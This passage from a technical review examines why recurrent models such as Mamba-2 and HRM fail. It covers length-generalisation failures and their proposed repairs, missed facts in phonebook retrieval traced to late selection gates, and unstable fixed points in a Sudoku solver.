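The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. They call this quantity Effective Remembrance. It is 0 if the deleted tokens made no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 given the full text. If the probabilities are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 given the shortened text, Effective Remembrance is half the sum of 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.05. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is 0.6, and the early tokens have changed which token is most likely.

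For ordinary text, the measure should stay near 0 while the deleted tokens are all far from $T$, then rise as the deletion reaches recent ones. In the failing Mamba-2 models at position 8,192, the curve instead jumps as soon as the first tokens are deleted and then gradually declines, according to *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, a blog post about the same work by Gu's research group, Goomba Lab. Removing a few tokens barely changes the length of an 8,192-token text, so the jump must come from the model's dependence on those particular tokens. Goomba Lab suggests that a model that always starts from a zero state relies on its first few tokens to move the state quickly away from zero, and so overfits to them.

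Effective Remembrance measures the influence of early tokens, which is not always harmful. For example, the first page of a detective story may well matter on the last. But in average text, early tokens should not have this much influence on a prediction thousands of tokens later.

### The drift and the hypothesis

The values in the hidden states also spread out. In the official 130m model, their standard deviation was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. A few heads in particular layers caused this growth, while most stayed steady. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a 370m model that read only line breaks. In one head whose variance grew sharply, a few components accounted for most of the increase.

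Buitrago Ruiz and Gu proposed the unexplored states hypothesis to explain these observations. A model's output depends on its current input and its state. The mix of words in a text is much the same at position 10,000 as at position 1,000. The inputs should therefore be familiar, but the states may not be, because training covers only those that arise within 2,048 steps of a zero starting state. With enough training, the model overfits to this limited set and handles other states badly.

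This would explain why longer training sequences help and why the failure appears only late in training. But some other fault could cause both the drift and the bad predictions, so testing the hypothesis required an intervention.

### Four starting states as a graded test

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on such states should fix it, even if the training sequences are short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the official Mamba-2 models for 100 steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training budget, and replaced the zero initial state in four ways.

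- **Random noise** draws every component from one normal distribution with mean zero.
- **Fitted noise** gives each layer and head its own normal distribution, with the mean and variance of the final states from recent training sequences.
- **State passing** starts each sequence from the final state of an unrelated sequence. One time in ten it starts from zero, so that the model can still handle the beginning of a text.
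- **Truncated backpropagation through time** cuts a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the final state of the previous one. The training signal does not pass back from one chunk to another.

The repairs are listed in order of how closely their starting states resemble those the model reaches on long texts. If the hypothesis is right, each repair should work better than the one before it.

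| Starting state | 370m | 780m | 1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement | not repaired | not repaired |
| Fitted noise | large improvement | large improvement | not repaired |
| State passing | repaired | repaired | repaired |
| Truncated backpropagation | repaired | repaired | repaired |

"Repaired" means that the model generalised to 32,000 tokens. In a separate test, random noise was enough to repair a 125m model, provided the noise was neither too weak nor too strong.

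This is strong evidence because all four versions had the same number of extra training steps. Random noise did not repair the larger models, so more training was not enough by itself. State passing also worked about as well as truncated backpropagation, although its starting states came from unrelated texts. The models therefore needed starting states like those that long documents produce, but did not need to train on longer documents.

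Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that fitted noise failed on the 1.3b model because the noise's components are independent, while those of a larger model's state depend on one another. One way to test this is to see whether noise with the same correlations as real states repairs the 1.3b model.

Models trained on 2,000-token sequences generalised to 128,000 tokens after 500 steps of state passing, about 0.1 percent of the original training budget. At half a million tokens per step, that is about 250 million tokens. The original Mamba needed 1,000 steps. The method also worked on Gated Linear Attention and RWKV-v6, two other recurrent language models, which had been trained on sequences of 512 and 256 tokens respectively.

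State passing also changed the Effective Remembrance curves. In the repaired Mamba-2 models, distant tokens had little influence, and influence rose gradually towards the most recent tokens.

### Tasks that need old information

Perplexity can stay steady on a long text even if the model ignores everything more than 2,048 tokens back. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore added three tasks that require information from far back in the text.

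In BABILong, the model answers questions about facts scattered through a long text. State passing and truncated backpropagation both improved the 780m model's answers, and its performance remained reasonable up to 256,000 tokens. In passkey retrieval, the model has to repeat a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler. Fine-tuning for this task used fitted noise because a state saved just after the model has given the passkey would be an odd starting state for another text. After fine-tuning with noise on 2,048-token sequences, the 780m model retrieved the number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. Models fine-tuned with noise could handle texts at least twice as long as models fine-tuned normally could.

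The third task was copying. A 45m model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 0.27 (± 0.03) to 0.47 (± 0.11). This is a clear improvement but only a partial repair, because the model still got more than half of the characters wrong. (Mamba models can also miss facts within their training length, for a different reason that the lookup tasks bring out.)

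### Why a large norm is not the cause

The norm of a state, the square root of the sum of its squared components, measures the state's overall size. It grows as the failing model runs past its training length. However, the repaired 130m model has a larger norm than the original at almost every position, so a large norm does not by itself explain the errors or justify limiting the norm. State passing stopped the norm from changing much after position 2,048, and the model learned to work with states of the size it now produces. An alarm set to a fixed norm threshold could therefore flag the repaired model and miss the faulty one.

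Measurements by Lu and colleagues on the 1.3b model also support this conclusion. The table combines two of their results on the same collection of books.

| Length (tokens) | Largest state norm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 161 | 9.5 |
| 4,000 | 166 | 10.5 |
| 8,000 | 876 | 25.5 |
| 16,000 | 1,241 | 115.7 |
| 32,000 | 1,202 | 634.3 |
| 64,000 | 1,243 | 1,479.5 |

The norm jumps at about the point where predictions start to fail. But from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens it hardly changes, while perplexity rises 13-fold. Something else must be getting worse, unless the norm is growing in other layers, which this measure could miss because it records only the largest norm in any layer.

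One possible cause of the errors is the state's direction. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) studies linear attention, a related recurrence whose state is a matrix, on tabular data. The model read up to 1,000 labelled examples in sequence during training and did worse when given more. Fixing the norm of each layer's state during training did not prevent this. As the number of examples grew, the state's direction moved further from where it was at 1,000, especially in the deeper layers. A version that did not read the examples in sequence approached a stable state. The experiment shows that growth in the norm alone does not explain the decline in that model, but it did not test whether correcting the direction would restore performance.

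Lu and colleagues attribute the errors to $A_t$, arguing that heads with eigenvalues close to 1 make the norm explode on long inputs and heads with eigenvalues close to 0 make it vanish. They multiplied the trained constant $a$ by a different factor in each layer and tuned the factors on 20 texts of the same length as the test inputs. At 64,000 tokens, perplexity fell from 1,479 to 4.7. It also fell from 9.5 to 4.4 at 2,000 tokens, where the model had been working normally, so the tuning must have done more than correct the failure on long inputs. The results show that changing how quickly the state fades can greatly reduce perplexity, but they don't show that the norm caused the failure.

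### The rival account: a state too large to learn forgetting

Chen and colleagues also think that Mamba overfits to short training sequences, but they attribute this to a state so large that it can hold nearly everything in a training sequence. They argue that the model therefore never learns to forget, and that on a longer text the stored tokens interfere with one another.

The interference follows from the unrolled update. Suppose that the model wants to recover the input from step $s$ and sets $C_t$ equal to $B_s$. It then reads

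$$y_t = (A_t \cdots A_{s+1})(B_s^{\top}B_s)\,x_s + \sum_{i \neq s} (A_t \cdots A_{i+1})(B_s^{\top}B_i)\,x_i$$

The first term is the content to be retrieved, and the sum is interference from every other token. The sum would be zero if all the vectors $B_i$ were at right angles to one another, but in Mamba-2 they have 128 components, so at most 128 of them can be. Two random unit vectors of that size have a dot product of about 0.09 in magnitude. If a head forgot nothing and its vectors were random, the interference would be about four times as large as the content to be retrieved after 2,048 tokens and eight times as large after 8,192. A trained model should do better, because its vectors are not random and its gates write some tokens only weakly, but the interference still grows with input length.

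To test whether real heads forget, Chen and colleagues tracked the product of the $A_t$ values in layer 38 of the 370m model. Three of the first eight heads forgot almost nothing, retaining more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens.

They then forced the model to forget without training it. One method multiplied every $A_t$ by 0.9999 and every $B_t$ by 0.75. The first factor alone leaves at most 44 percent of a token's contribution after 8,192 steps and 4 percent after 32,768. The other method kept only the last $r$ tokens in the state, by subtracting what remained of the earlier state:

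$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - (A_t \cdots A_{t-r+1})\,h_{t-r}$$

Both reduced the failure on long inputs, although the first worsened predictions on short texts. The result by Lu and colleagues also fits. Before tuning separate factors, they multiplied $a$ by 2 or 3 in every layer, which makes old content fade faster. This kept the perplexity of a 2.7b Mamba-2 model from exploding.

Chen and colleagues found further evidence when they trained a 370m model from scratch on 512-token sequences and tested passkey retrieval during training. As training went on, the model improved on texts shorter than 512 tokens and got worse on longer ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model gradually stopped forgetting.

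### How much training length a state needs

If a model learns to forget only when its state overflows, a larger state should need longer training sequences. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. They gave each model texts of a million tokens and counted it as having learned to forget if its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The shortest training length that passed this test fitted a straight line:

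$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N_S - 4.469$$

$N_S$ is the number of components in the state, in millions, and $T_{\text{forget}}$ is in thousands of tokens. The line gives the following lengths.

| Model | State size (millions) | Training length needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 47m | 1.6 | 3,800 |
| 85m | 2.4 | 7,900 |
| 130m | 4.8 | 20,400 |
| 370m | 12.9 | 62,000 |
| 780m | 19.3 | 95,000 |

The line fits very closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.999, but it gives a negative length for the smallest model, whose state has 0.8 million components. The figure for the 780m model is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues found that this model still generalised poorly at training lengths below 128,000, which agrees with the line only if they tried no lengths between 95,000 and 128,000. State size and parameter count rose together, so the experiment cannot show which of them sets the length. Changing the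 state size while holding the parameter count nearly constant would show whether state size does.

Models that learned to forget still retained some old information. The longest text from which a model could retrieve a passkey grew exponentially with state size, and the 370m model was nearly perfect at 256,000 tokens. The filler in this task is repetitive, so a longer text adds little new information to store.

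### Where the two accounts meet and conflict

Both accounts correctly predict that failure becomes more likely with shorter training sequences, larger models and more training. Several of the interventions are also consistent with both. Keeping only the last $r$ tokens removes the interference, but it also returns the state to one that the model could have reached in training. State passing exposes the model to new states, but it also starts each sequence with information left over from an unrelated text. Since that information is best forgotten, state passing may well teach the model to forget, and the fall in Effective Remembrance after state passing suggests that it does.

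The accounts conflict over how long the training sequences must be. According to the line, the 370m model needs sequences of about 62,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired it in 100 training steps with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues also passed states between sequences, by default over chains of 12, and still found the threshold.

The different tests may explain part of this. A model that works at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens could still fail somewhere in a million. Chen and colleagues also chose their learning rates and checkpoints by passkey retrieval, which could favour models that retain more. The two papers also disagree about the training length of the official Mamba-2 models, which Chen and colleagues give as 8,000 tokens and the other paper gives as 2,048. The second figure is more likely to be right, since Gu, who co-wrote that paper, also co-created Mamba. Training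 the same model with each recipe and testing both versions at a million tokens would show whether a contradiction remains.

### Other changes to training that help

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that neither account is complete. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026), transformers also lost their ability to handle long inputs as training continued. A standard transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token, so it has no fixed-size state to overflow. An overfull state therefore cannot be the general cause of this kind of overfitting. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, sped up this decline. Dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, slowed it, especially when applied just before each layer's weight matrix.

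Vasylenko and colleagues also continued training a 1.3B Mamba-2 model on half a billion tokens. Without dropout, the model never found a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler. With dropout in the better position, it always found the fact at that length, and at 32,000 tokens it succeeded in up to 45 percent of cases. The researchers had not changed the initial state, but dropout also disturbs the inputs to the gates and may have led the model through a wider range of states. Comparing the states during training with and without dropout would show whether it did.

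They also repeated the copying task. At 300 tokens, their 45m model copied 43 percent of characters correctly with weight decay, 46 percent without it and 58 percent with the best form of dropout. Even the lowest of these results is close to the 47 percent that state passing achieved in the earlier experiment. State passing did raise accuracy from 27 to 47 percent in that experiment, but ordinary training settings evidently matter as much for this task.

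Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, rescaled the gradient at intervals as it passed back through the sequence, leaving the model's forward computation unchanged. In all 14 tests, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, language models trained this way on 4,000-token sequences had a lower loss than those trained without rescaling.

In one of Jiang's experiments, a model had to recall stored pairs, and blocking the signal every 128 tokens reduced its accuracy from 96.3 percent to 0.6 percent. State passing and truncated backpropagation also block the signal at the start of each sequence. They can train a model to cope with a long past, but they don't directly train it to store a fact that it will need several sequences later.

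### Experiments that would separate the accounts

As with the one-neuron memory, the state may have lost the information, or the readout may be misreading it. To help tell which, an engineer could take the failing 1.3b model at position 16,000, place a five-digit number 100 tokens earlier, and train a probe to read the number from the state. If the probe succeeded where the model failed, the number would still be there and the rest of the model would be misreading an unfamiliar state. If the probe worked at position 2,000 but failed at 16,000, interference would be more likely.

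Another test would repeat state passing with the weights that produce $\Delta_t$, $A_t$ and $B_t$ frozen, so that the model could learn to read its long-run states but could not directly learn to forget. Fixing the errors completely would support the unexplored states hypothesis, while fixing none of them would support the inability to forget hypothesis. The test would not fully separate the two, because changes in one layer alter the inputs to the gates in the next. The engineer should therefore also measure how much of the first token each head retains before and after training. If the repaired model forgot much faster, an inability to forget could still explain the original errors.

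## Mamba on lookup tasks: missed facts traced to late gates

Mamba models also miss facts in texts shorter than their training sequences, where unfamiliar states are unlikely to be the cause. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) traced one such failure to the selection gates, which barely distinguish the fact the model needs from the surrounding text in the layers that matter most.

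### Failure on a phonebook

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, gave models with 8 billion parameters a synthetic phonebook of names and random numbers, then asked for one person's number. A transformer was almost always right up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. The Mamba models' wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the right places, so the state had kept some of the information.

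The usual explanation for missed facts is limited capacity, because the state has a fixed size, as the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* points out. If the question comes after the phonebook, the model must store every entry because it might need any of them. As this explanation predicts, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that pretrained Mamba-2 models recall facts less accurately when the prompt contains more of them.

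Limited state capacity is a much weaker explanation when the question comes first, an arrangement called query-first retrieval. The model then has to keep only one ten-digit number, about 33 bits, while a single layer's state in Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 model has 1,048,576 components. Putting the name first helped their Mamba models, but accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew, well before it reached 4,096 tokens.

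Yarden and colleagues studied this remaining failure in two models. Nvidia-Mamba, released by Waleffe and colleagues, is an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 56 layers. Codestral-Mamba, from Mistral, is a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 64 layers and further training to follow instructions and write code. Most experiments used phonebooks of 150 entries for Nvidia-Mamba and 400 for Codestral-Mamba, which was more accurate throughout. At roughly 16 tokens per entry, 150 entries come to about 2,400 tokens, well within Nvidia-Mamba's training length.

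### What the gate has to do

The selection gate $\Delta_t$ is easiest to follow when the state is a single number and the decay constant $a$ is 1. In that case, as *Mamba* (2023) shows, the update reduces to

$$g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_t+b)}}, \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

Here $d_t = w^{\top}u_t$ is a score computed from the current token's representation $u_t$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The fraction kept, $1-g_t$, equals $e^{-\Delta_t}$, so a higher score opens the gate wider.

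Suppose a head writes a digit from the right phone number with $g = 0.9$ and then reads 1,000 tokens from other entries. If the gate is 0.001 for each of those tokens, about 33 percent of the digit's value remains at the end. If it is 0.01, only 0.004 percent remains. If the gate is 0.001 for every token, including the digit, old content fades slowly, but the head writes the digit so weakly that it is no easier to find than any other digit in the phonebook. A head can store the right number only if its gate opens for the entry the question asks about (the target) and stays nearly closed for the other entries (the distractors).

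This is difficult because the gate depends only on $u_t$. In a GRU, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so the same input can have different effects in different contexts. At the bottom of a Mamba model, a 7 in the target entry has the same representation as a 7 in a distractor, except for what a short convolution mixes in from the three preceding tokens. The lower layers have to compare the name in the entry with the name in the question and add the result to the representations of the digits before the gates in higher layers can treat the two 7s differently.

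### Two prompts that differ by one word

To find where this process fails, Yarden and colleagues wrote each prompt in two versions. The unmarked version gives the name, then the phonebook, and then asks for the number. The marked version only adds the word "target" before the right entry, which takes at most two tokens and doesn't change the number to remember.

The marker greatly improved both models' accuracy. On long phonebooks, it more than doubled Nvidia-Mamba's accuracy, which had been below 50%. With the marker, accuracy still fell as phonebooks got longer, but less steeply.

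The two runs differ in almost nothing but the marker, so comparing them isolates the fault well. If the state were too small for the number, or if the model could not read the number back at the end, a marker in the middle of the phonebook should not help much. It did help, so the model must have been failing to recognise the entry or to act on that recognition. Any internal difference between the two runs could therefore be the cause.

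However, the marker both places the signal of relevance near the digits and removes the need to compare names. Yarden and colleagues emphasise the distance between the question and the entry, but comparing names may be just as hard for the model. Repeating the question on the line above the target entry, without a marker, would reduce the distance but still require the comparison.

### Working backwards from the answer

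Yarden and colleagues first used probes to check whether the state held the answer. For this experiment they replaced the phone numbers with professions from a list of 20, which reduced the probe's task to 20-way classification. They recorded the state at points after the target entry and trained a separate linear probe for each layer, on 12,000 prompts.

The probes recovered the target's profession more accurately from the marked runs, and from considerably earlier layers. This suggests that the unmarked runs store the answer poorly in the first place, but does not prove it, because each probe had about 21 million weights and could have used information that the model ignores. Professions are also easier to store than phone numbers, since each is a single token.

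Yarden and colleagues next examined the gates that control what the state stores. They averaged the scores $d_t$ over all the heads in a layer and subtracted the distractors' average from the target's. In marked runs, the difference was larger and appeared in earlier layers. They averaged $d_t$ because averaging $\Delta_t$, a nonlinear function of the score, gave misleading results. For example, with $b = 0$, two heads with scores of −6 and 2 have the same average score as two heads at −2, but their average $\Delta_t$ is 1.06 instead of 0.13. Either average can hide a few heads that separate the target well, but the later gate probes avoid this by using every head's value.

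### Changing the gates of ten tokens

The evidence so far shows only that poor gating accompanies poor recall. To test whether it causes poor recall, Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values for the ten digits of the target number in the marked and unmarked versions of a prompt. They then ran each version again with the gate values from the other. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the unmarked prompt's own gate values by a constant. They used 500 phonebooks for each model.

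| Prompt | Gates at the ten target digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | replaced with those from the marked run | rises nearly to the marked level |
| Marked | replaced with those from the unmarked run | falls to the unmarked level |
| Unmarked | multiplied by a constant above 1 | nearly perfect |
| Unmarked | multiplied by a constant below 1 | close to zero at the extreme |

The two replacements are strong evidence that the marker helps by improving the gate values. Better gate values alone produce nearly all of the marker's benefit, and the benefit disappears without them. The values also come from a nearly identical prompt with the same phone number, so the patch is less likely to create a state the model would never reach on its own. The change affects only ten tokens, but it replaces 71,680 gate values because Nvidia-Mamba has 128 heads in each of its 56 layers.

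The first replacement left the gates for the distractors as they were in the unmarked run, and accuracy still recovered. The model was therefore closing its gates to distractors about as well as in the marked run, and the errors came from writing the target too weakly.

Multiplying the gates, which the paper calls oracle scaling, also rules out capacity as the limit on this task. With the same state size and phonebook, the model could answer almost perfectly once it wrote the number strongly enough.

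But oracle scaling requires someone to know where the answer is before the model runs, so it is not a repair. Opening the gates wider also erases more of what a head already holds. If $a = 1$ and $\Delta_t$ is 0.1 for each of the ten digits, a head keeps 37 percent of what it held before the number. Tripling the gate values reduces this to 5 percent. The loss hardly matters in a phonebook where only one number is needed, but in an ordinary document the head could lose something the model needs later.

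### Relevance that arrives too late

To investigate why the gates don't take the values that would solve the task, Yarden and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of distractors, first using the token's representation and then using the gates. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

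Probes could read relevance from the representation within one or two layers when the marker was present, but without it they kept improving until nearly the tenth layer. Relevance took even longer to become fully readable in the gates. In both versions, it began to appear there at about the layer where it first appeared in the representation, then took roughly ten more layers.

To find out which layers mattered, they repeated the experiment, replacing the gate values in the first layer alone, then in the first two, and so on up to the whole network. Accuracy rose in many small steps, mostly in the early and middle layers. Replacing the digits' whole representations gave a very similar curve. A layer uses these representations to compute everything it writes and reads, so the similarity suggests that the gates are the main faulty component in those layers.

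The two parts of the delay point to different causes. In the lowest layers, the representation does not yet show which entry is relevant, so no gate that depends only on the current token could respond correctly. In some of the later layers that matter, a linear probe could already read relevance perfectly, but the gates still did not reflect it. Since the calculation of $d_t$ is also linear, a gate with different weights could have responded to the same signal. This suggests that the cause in those layers is training rather than the architecture. Yarden and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes, and suggest that ordinary training may reward models mainly for using nearby text.

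A high AUC may also overstate how useful the signal is. At an AUC of 0.99, each distractor still has a 1 percent chance of scoring higher than the target. In a phonebook with 399 distractors, about four would outscore the target on average, and a gate that followed this signal would write their numbers strongly too.

The replacements show that weak gates cause the errors, but the claim that late information causes the weak gates is based on comparing layers. Nobody has made the signal arrive earlier in an unmarked prompt, for instance by retraining, and checked whether the gates improve. Yarden and colleagues also tested only phonebooks and similar lists, where relevance means matching a name. In ordinary text, it may be much less clear which words a later question will need. They could not test Mamba-3, the next version, because only small models were available.

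### Repairs that do not need the answer's position

An engineer could try to fix the late gates by running the prompt twice. On the first pass, a probe in a middle layer would pick out the tokens that look relevant. On the second, the model would raise its gates for those tokens in every layer. This would double the computation needed to process the prompt, and a probe trained on phonebooks might fail to pick out relevant tokens in other kinds of text.

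Another option is to let the gate depend on the stored state, as it does in a GRU. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, proposed this because identical tokens can play different roles, like the 1s in the number 111.11. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, then compared three gates in small models with a single recurrent layer. One gate depended on the current input, one on the previous state, and one on both:

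$$g_t = \sigma(w_x x_t + w_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1. Setting $w_h$ to zero gives the first kind of gate, and setting $w_x$ to zero gives the second. The table shows test accuracy (%) without the constant $b$.

| Gate depends on | Recall the token after a trigger | Copy five symbols, skip blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | 0.5 | 26.7 |
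| Previous state | 83.6 | 9.0 |
| Both | 99.6 | 88.1 |

In the first task, a trigger token appears twice, and after the second appearance the model has to output the token that followed the first. The right gate value for a token depends on the token just before it, so a gate computed from the current input alone fails. For models whose state is a single number, Zattra and colleagues proved that such a gate cannot solve the task even with three possible tokens and sequences of five. A gate computed from the state can solve it at any length. The trigger pushes the state to a large value, which opens the gate. The next token then replaces that value, and the gate almost closes. In the copying task, the current token alone determines whether it should be stored, and a gate computed from the input does better.

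*Mamba* reports perfect accuracy on a version of the trigger task with sequences of up to a million tokens, but its model had two layers and a vocabulary of 16 instead of 1,024. A second layer can compensate for the gate's limited information because the first layer can add context to each token before the second computes its gates. In the phonebook task, compensating this way can take up to ten layers.

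A state-dependent gate is less certain to fix the phonebook failure. In Zattra and colleagues' design, each component's gate depends on that component's own stored value and not on the rest of the state. Checking whether two names match probably involves many components, so the model might still need several layers. The new gate also makes the update non-linear, which rules out the fast parallel method that Mamba uses in training, though slower iterative methods may replace it. Zattra and colleagues have not tested these gates in a language model.

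In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues describe a correction that works at run time without knowing the answer's position. In five Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found a bottleneck in the constant $b$ of a layer about 85 percent of the way through the network. Adjusting the model's activity in directions that are sensitive to the gate raised accuracy at finding a fact in a long text from 84 to 92 percent. This is probably a different fault from the one in the phonebook task, because it lies much deeper in the network and $b$ is the same for every token, so $b$ alone cannot distinguish a target from a distractor.

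The usual repair is to add attention layers. Waleffe and colleagues built a model with 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers, and after further training on long texts it answered perfectly from phonebooks of more than 150,000 tokens. The attention layers may bypass the faulty gates rather than correct them. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) found that retrieval in the hybrid models they studied depended entirely on the attention layers.

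### A probe that always gave the same answer

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran sentences through a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba model and trained a small classifier on its final state. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatically acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the classifier labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, was exactly 0 in all three runs.

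Wagh and Singh attribute this to the final states pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 even for sentences about unrelated subjects. They propose that writing every token with the same weights pushes all states in nearly the same direction, and that slow forgetting lets this shared part build up. The classifier would then receive almost the same input for every sentence and do best by always choosing the more common label.

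Their other results make this explanation doubtful. A classifier trained on the same kind of final state reached 79.0 percent on SST-2, a sentiment dataset with two classes of about equal size. It could not have done so if the states were effectively identical. They also read the model's output at the end of every 32 tokens. In their sentence-similarity test, these outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, slightly higher than the 0.9992 for final states, but a classifier trained on such outputs scored 0.246 on CoLA. Near-identical directions are therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

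Hidden states can have a high cosine similarity and still contain readable information. The vectors (1000, 1) and (1000, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, yet the sign of the second component separates them without error. A classifier may still be hard to train to make this distinction if the first component dominates its input.

The paper's one intervention changes how the model writes to its state:

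$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t - \eta\,\frac{h_{t-1}^{\top}B_t x_t}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert^2}\,h_{t-1}$$

The last term reduces the part of each new write that points in the same direction as the existing state. Setting $\eta = 1$ would remove that part entirely, but Wagh and Singh used 0.5 and did not retrain the model. The average similarity stayed at 0.9999, so the intervention did not remove the supposed cause, and the match with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.316 to 0.259. They also did not run it on CoLA, where the collapse occurred, so it could not show whether more varied directions would fix the failure. Wagh and Singh call their account a hypothesis and leave direct tests to later work.

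A simple test would change only the classifier's input. Before training their state probes, Yarden and colleagues standardised each component by subtracting its average over many states and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes whatever all the states have in common. Wagh and Singh normalised each state only across its own components, which does not remove the shared part. They also averaged the 16 numbers that the state holds for each channel, which could have discarded the information that CoLA needs. If the classifier worked with standardised states, or with all 16 numbers, the collapse would be a fault in the probe and not in Mamba's memory.

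## A Sudoku solver: failures traced to unstable and false fixed points

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small looped model that solves puzzles. Unlike a Mamba layer, it can have several fixed points. It sometimes fails because its hidden state leaves a correct answer or stays at a wrong one.

### Segments, supervision and the one-step gradient

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described HRM, a network with 27 million parameters and two modules. The low-level module updates its state several times for each update of the high-level module, and the readout turns the high-level state into a complete grid. A short series of these updates makes up a segment, and the model runs up to 16 segments per puzzle. They tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, where a good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack 22 times per puzzle on average. After training on 1,000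 puzzles and rearranged versions of them, HRM solved 55 percent of the test puzzles.

The division into two modules matters little. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced them with a single module of the same total depth and got similar accuracy. A segment can therefore count as one step of an ordinary recurrent network:

$$h_{i+1} = F(h_i, x), \qquad \hat y_i = R(h_i)$$

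Here $x$ is the puzzle, which stays the same throughout, and $\hat y_i$ is the grid that the readout produces after segment $i$.

During training, the model must produce the full solution after every segment, and each segment's error adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. The hidden state carries over to the next segment, but the training signal does not pass back between segments. Within a segment, the signal passes back through only the last update of each module, which is two of the six updates. This shortcut, called the one-step gradient, keeps memory use constant however long the model runs.

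Wang and colleagues justify it by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point $h^*$. Writing $\theta$ for the weights, the fixed point satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, x; \theta)$. If the weights change slightly, the fixed point moves, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} = J\,\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h^*$. Solving for the derivative gives

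$$\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} = (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \cdots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

provided that all the eigenvalues of $J$ are smaller than 1 in size. The term with $J^k$ is the lasting effect of the weights' influence $k$ steps earlier. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, $I$.

The one-step approximation therefore needs a state that has stopped moving and a Jacobian that is small there. For a single neuron with a slope of 0.07 at its fixed point, the full sum is 1.075, so the approximation misses only 7 percent of the gradient. With a slope of 0.9, the sum is 10 and the approximation misses 90 percent. In a large network, the missing fraction differs between directions, so the approximate gradient can also point the wrong way. If the state is still moving, the derivation doesn't apply.

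Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) pointed out in *Less is More* that HRM makes only four updates before it applies the shortcut. Both states were still changing even in the longer runs that Wang and colleagues plotted.

### Failure with one empty cell

The derivation also assumes that the model stops updating its state once it has the right answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that this holds for the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Once HRM had solved one, later segments did not change the answer.

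HRM sometimes failed even on very easy puzzles, made by blanking one row or just one cell of a completed grid. It often found the answer in the first segment or two and then replaced it with a wrong one. It held a correct answer only about 75 percent of the time. Occasionally, with only one cell to fill, it was wrong in every segment. This is possible because the readout produces all 81 cells afresh, so the model can overwrite the given clues.

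Ren and Liu attribute this to the training. Because the one-step gradient separates the segments, each one learns on its own to turn a very hard puzzle into a finished grid, and the training set contains no easy puzzles. Late in training, an early segment may leave a partial solution in the state for the next segment to complete, which gives the model some practice at finishing, but they argue that this practice comes too late and is too haphazard to teach stability. It might also be insufficient because a late segment on a hard puzzle still receives the original sparse grid as input, whereas a puzzle with one empty cell has 80 clues, which is unlike any input in training.

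They fixed this by adding one easier copy of each puzzle to the training data, with a random share of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, the state no longer drifted after reaching the answer, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

This is good evidence that the lack of easy puzzles caused the instability. It is weaker evidence against the one-step gradient, because the repaired model used the same gradient and was stable. It is also unclear why accuracy on hard puzzles rose, since HRM already kept its answer whenever it solved one. The extra copies also enlarged the training set, so a control with the same number of extra hard puzzles would show whether it mattered that the copies were easier.

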